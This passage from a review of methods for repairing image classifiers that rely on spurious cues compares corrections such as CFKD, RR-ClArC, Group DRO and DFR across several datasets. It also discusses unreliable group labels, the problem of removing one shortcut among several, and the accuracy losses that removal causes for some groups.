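- Camelyon17, images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, in which the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals
- Follicles, images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, in which the cue is size

They made two versions of each set except Follicles. In the symmetric version, 98% of the pictures in each class had the usual value of the cue. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed. Each version had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings, so a rare group had eight training and two validation pictures. Follicles kept its original 1,507 images, which had a milder natural imbalance.

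The team trained a ResNet-18 on each version and applied every correction to the same faulty network. With the true group labels, the average of the four groups' test accuracies was:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
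| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
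| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

The three methods based on explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD was the most consistent, coming first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. But knowing the cue did not guarantee a good repair. On the symmetric Smiling data, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to only 51.2%. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why CFKD failed there, because judging the altered tissue images takes an expert.

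Bender led the team that introduced CFKD in 2023, and both authors have since published on it, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The set-up also favoured CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse eight training pictures per group, although its developers recommend separate ones. The faulty networks had usually memorised those pictures already, so little loss was left to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group, it came second.

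The ranking of the methods can change with more data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.2% for DFR and 86.3% for Group DRO, against 74.1% for ordinary training.

### Repair without given labels

Because builders rarely have group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the maps, using what they knew about the cue. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

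SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares. For the symmetric Smiling data, it assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. It could not separate the Blond pictures by gender and often sorted them by background colour instead. It also separated some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue. The background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this against.

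Poor labels affected RR-ClArC most. Its average group accuracy dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric Smiling data and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where it did worse than the uncorrected network. The other three methods that need group labels still improved on the uncorrected network in all five cases, though often by less.

Pahde and colleagues propose a way to reduce the labelling work. An expert confirms a few pictures that contain the cue, and the method uses them to calculate a concept direction $v$. It then ranks the remaining pictures by $v \cdot a$, and the expert checks the highest-ranked ones. The corrected labels give a better direction for the next round. This can save a lot of work if the network represents the cue along a single direction, but someone still has to find the first examples.

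A second problem was choosing the settings, such as the layer at which to apply a correction. When a rare group has two validation pictures, getting one more right raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A network that recognises only 30% of such a group has a 9% chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will probably find some that do well by luck. On the asymmetric Blond data, P-ClArC did best on the validation pictures when the team applied it after the first layer, but best on the test pictures when they applied it at the sixth position.

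In another case, a good repair existed but the team had no way of recognising it. When RR-ClArC was used on the symmetric Smiling data with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 highest-ranked networks would have done about as well as the best network with true labels. But a much worse network scored higher on the validation pictures, some of which were mislabelled.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

A repair can also show whether the diagnosis was right. If a network misclassifies waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, ending that reliance should reduce these errors. If the errors remain, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Pahde and colleagues include this check in their Reveal2Revise procedure, in which the builder finds a bias, models it, corrects the network and then evaluates it again.

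The test only works if the correction removes the network's reliance on the cue. DFR hardly improved the network trained on the symmetric Squares data, although the background was known to be the cue. A builder who had only suspected the background might have abandoned a correct diagnosis. After the repair, the builder therefore has to change the cue in some test pictures and see whether the network's answers still change. If they do, the repair has failed and the diagnosis remains untested. If they don't and the errors persist, the cue was at most part of the cause.

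Fewer errors after the repair are good evidence for the diagnosis, especially if removing something random does not have the same effect. They don't prove that the network now uses the right features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluations only confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, and that removing those shortcuts can lead the model to exploit others.

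### Removing one shortcut of several

Earlier work on repair had assumed that the training data contained a single shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two possible shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. They found that mitigating one shortcut made models rely more on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet, and proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble to avoid this.

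Alavi later saw the same pattern with Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first network's errors. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model in which the proper evidence and each cue add to or subtract from the score for the right answer. Suppose the bird contributes 2 points, the background 2 and a watermark 3. A cue that points to the wrong class subtracts its points, and the answer is right if the total is positive:

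| Misleading cues | Both cues in use | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Background | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Watermark | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the background makes the network fail on pictures where only the watermark is misleading. The watermark has no more influence than before, but the background no longer helps to outweigh it. The lowest total still improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. It is not always necessary to remove every cue, because the network answers correctly in every group once the proper evidence outweighs the remaining cues combined.

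Results were similar for photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds pictures as a second cue alongside the background, and removed cues by training on edited pictures in which they no longer predicted the class. Removing the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

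The losses were much larger with more cues. Alavi trained networks on cat and dog pictures with eight artificial cues and removed four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the remaining cues were misleading. Having so many cues also made them harder to detect, because changing one seldom changed the answer when the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers detected no cues in three of five runs, but measuring changes in the score revealed all eight.

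How cues interact in other networks is less clear. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on transformers, describes cases where a model's performance with several shortcuts fell between its levels with the individual shortcuts, but does not explain why. Some cues are also harder to remove than others. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that its corrections on UrbanCars removed the background's effect slightly more completely than the object's, and that the object interacts more with the features of the nearby car.

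### Groups that lose accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, even when it is the only one. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why, using a model with more weights than training examples. The correct rule is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

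Many combinations of weights fit this example, and the standard solution is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it learns $z_1 + s$, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Substituting for $s$ gives

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

Removing the spurious feature increases the error if $\alpha$ is 1.5, because the feature supplies most of the missing weight on $z_2$, but reduces it if $\alpha$ is −2. Which case applies is impossible to tell from the single training example, because $z_2$ never varies. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data, so that the spurious feature is unrelated to the target, does not guarantee that removing the feature will help.

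They then trained small networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise whether someone was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for earrings, the spurious feature:

| Group | Share of people | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
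| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The worst group gained almost 26 points, and the overall loss of one point seems small in comparison. But the group of people who wore both lipstick and earrings lost nearly 11 points. Which of these changes matters more depends on what the model is for.

The changes were larger for a model that detects toxic comments. Removing words for identities, such as "gay" and "Chinese", raised accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" by 19 points but lowered it on toxic ones by 40. The original model had probably got many of the toxic ones right just because they contained the word. It had learned this association partly from the training labels, since raters had marked some comments as toxic simply for calling someone gay.

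Khani and Liang offer a second explanation for the problem that Li and colleagues later described. In their linear model, removing one of two related spurious features can increase the weight on the other, in one example from 2/3 to 1. The network therefore relies more on the remaining cue, whereas in Alavi's model it only loses a cue that had offset the remaining one. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as a second spurious feature in the lipstick task, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

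Additional unlabelled pictures can reduce the loss of accuracy. Khani and Liang had the network with the earrings label classify 50,000 of them, then trained a new network without that label on these answers and the original examples. The new network was right 83.2% of the time overall and 58.7% for people wearing only earrings, so it kept most of both advantages. The method did not help much with the toxic comments.

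### Correct diagnoses and poor edits

Alavi has also tried to automate the whole process. Language models compare pictures that a network gets wrong with ones it gets confidently right, and suggest cues that could explain the difference. The method then edits each suspected cue in some pictures, measures how the network's score changes, and retrains the network on edited pictures. From the mistakes alone, it correctly identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars and gender in CelebA.

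The success of the repair depended on the edits. Exact edits came from a ready-made collection for each dataset, while an image generator produced the others:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available |

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the background. On CelebA, the method identified the right cue but had no usable edit for it, so the network did not improve. Alavi concludes that the method is limited by its editing rather than its discovery of cues. These results need independent confirmation, partly because Alavi discloses using AI tools to draft the proofs, design the experiments and write the code.

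A wrong edit can do more harm than a weak one. In watermarked Waterbirds pictures, Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited training pictures with one of the other class but kept the old label. When the edits covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. CFKD has a similar weakness, because a teacher who misjudges an altered picture adds a wrong label to the training data.
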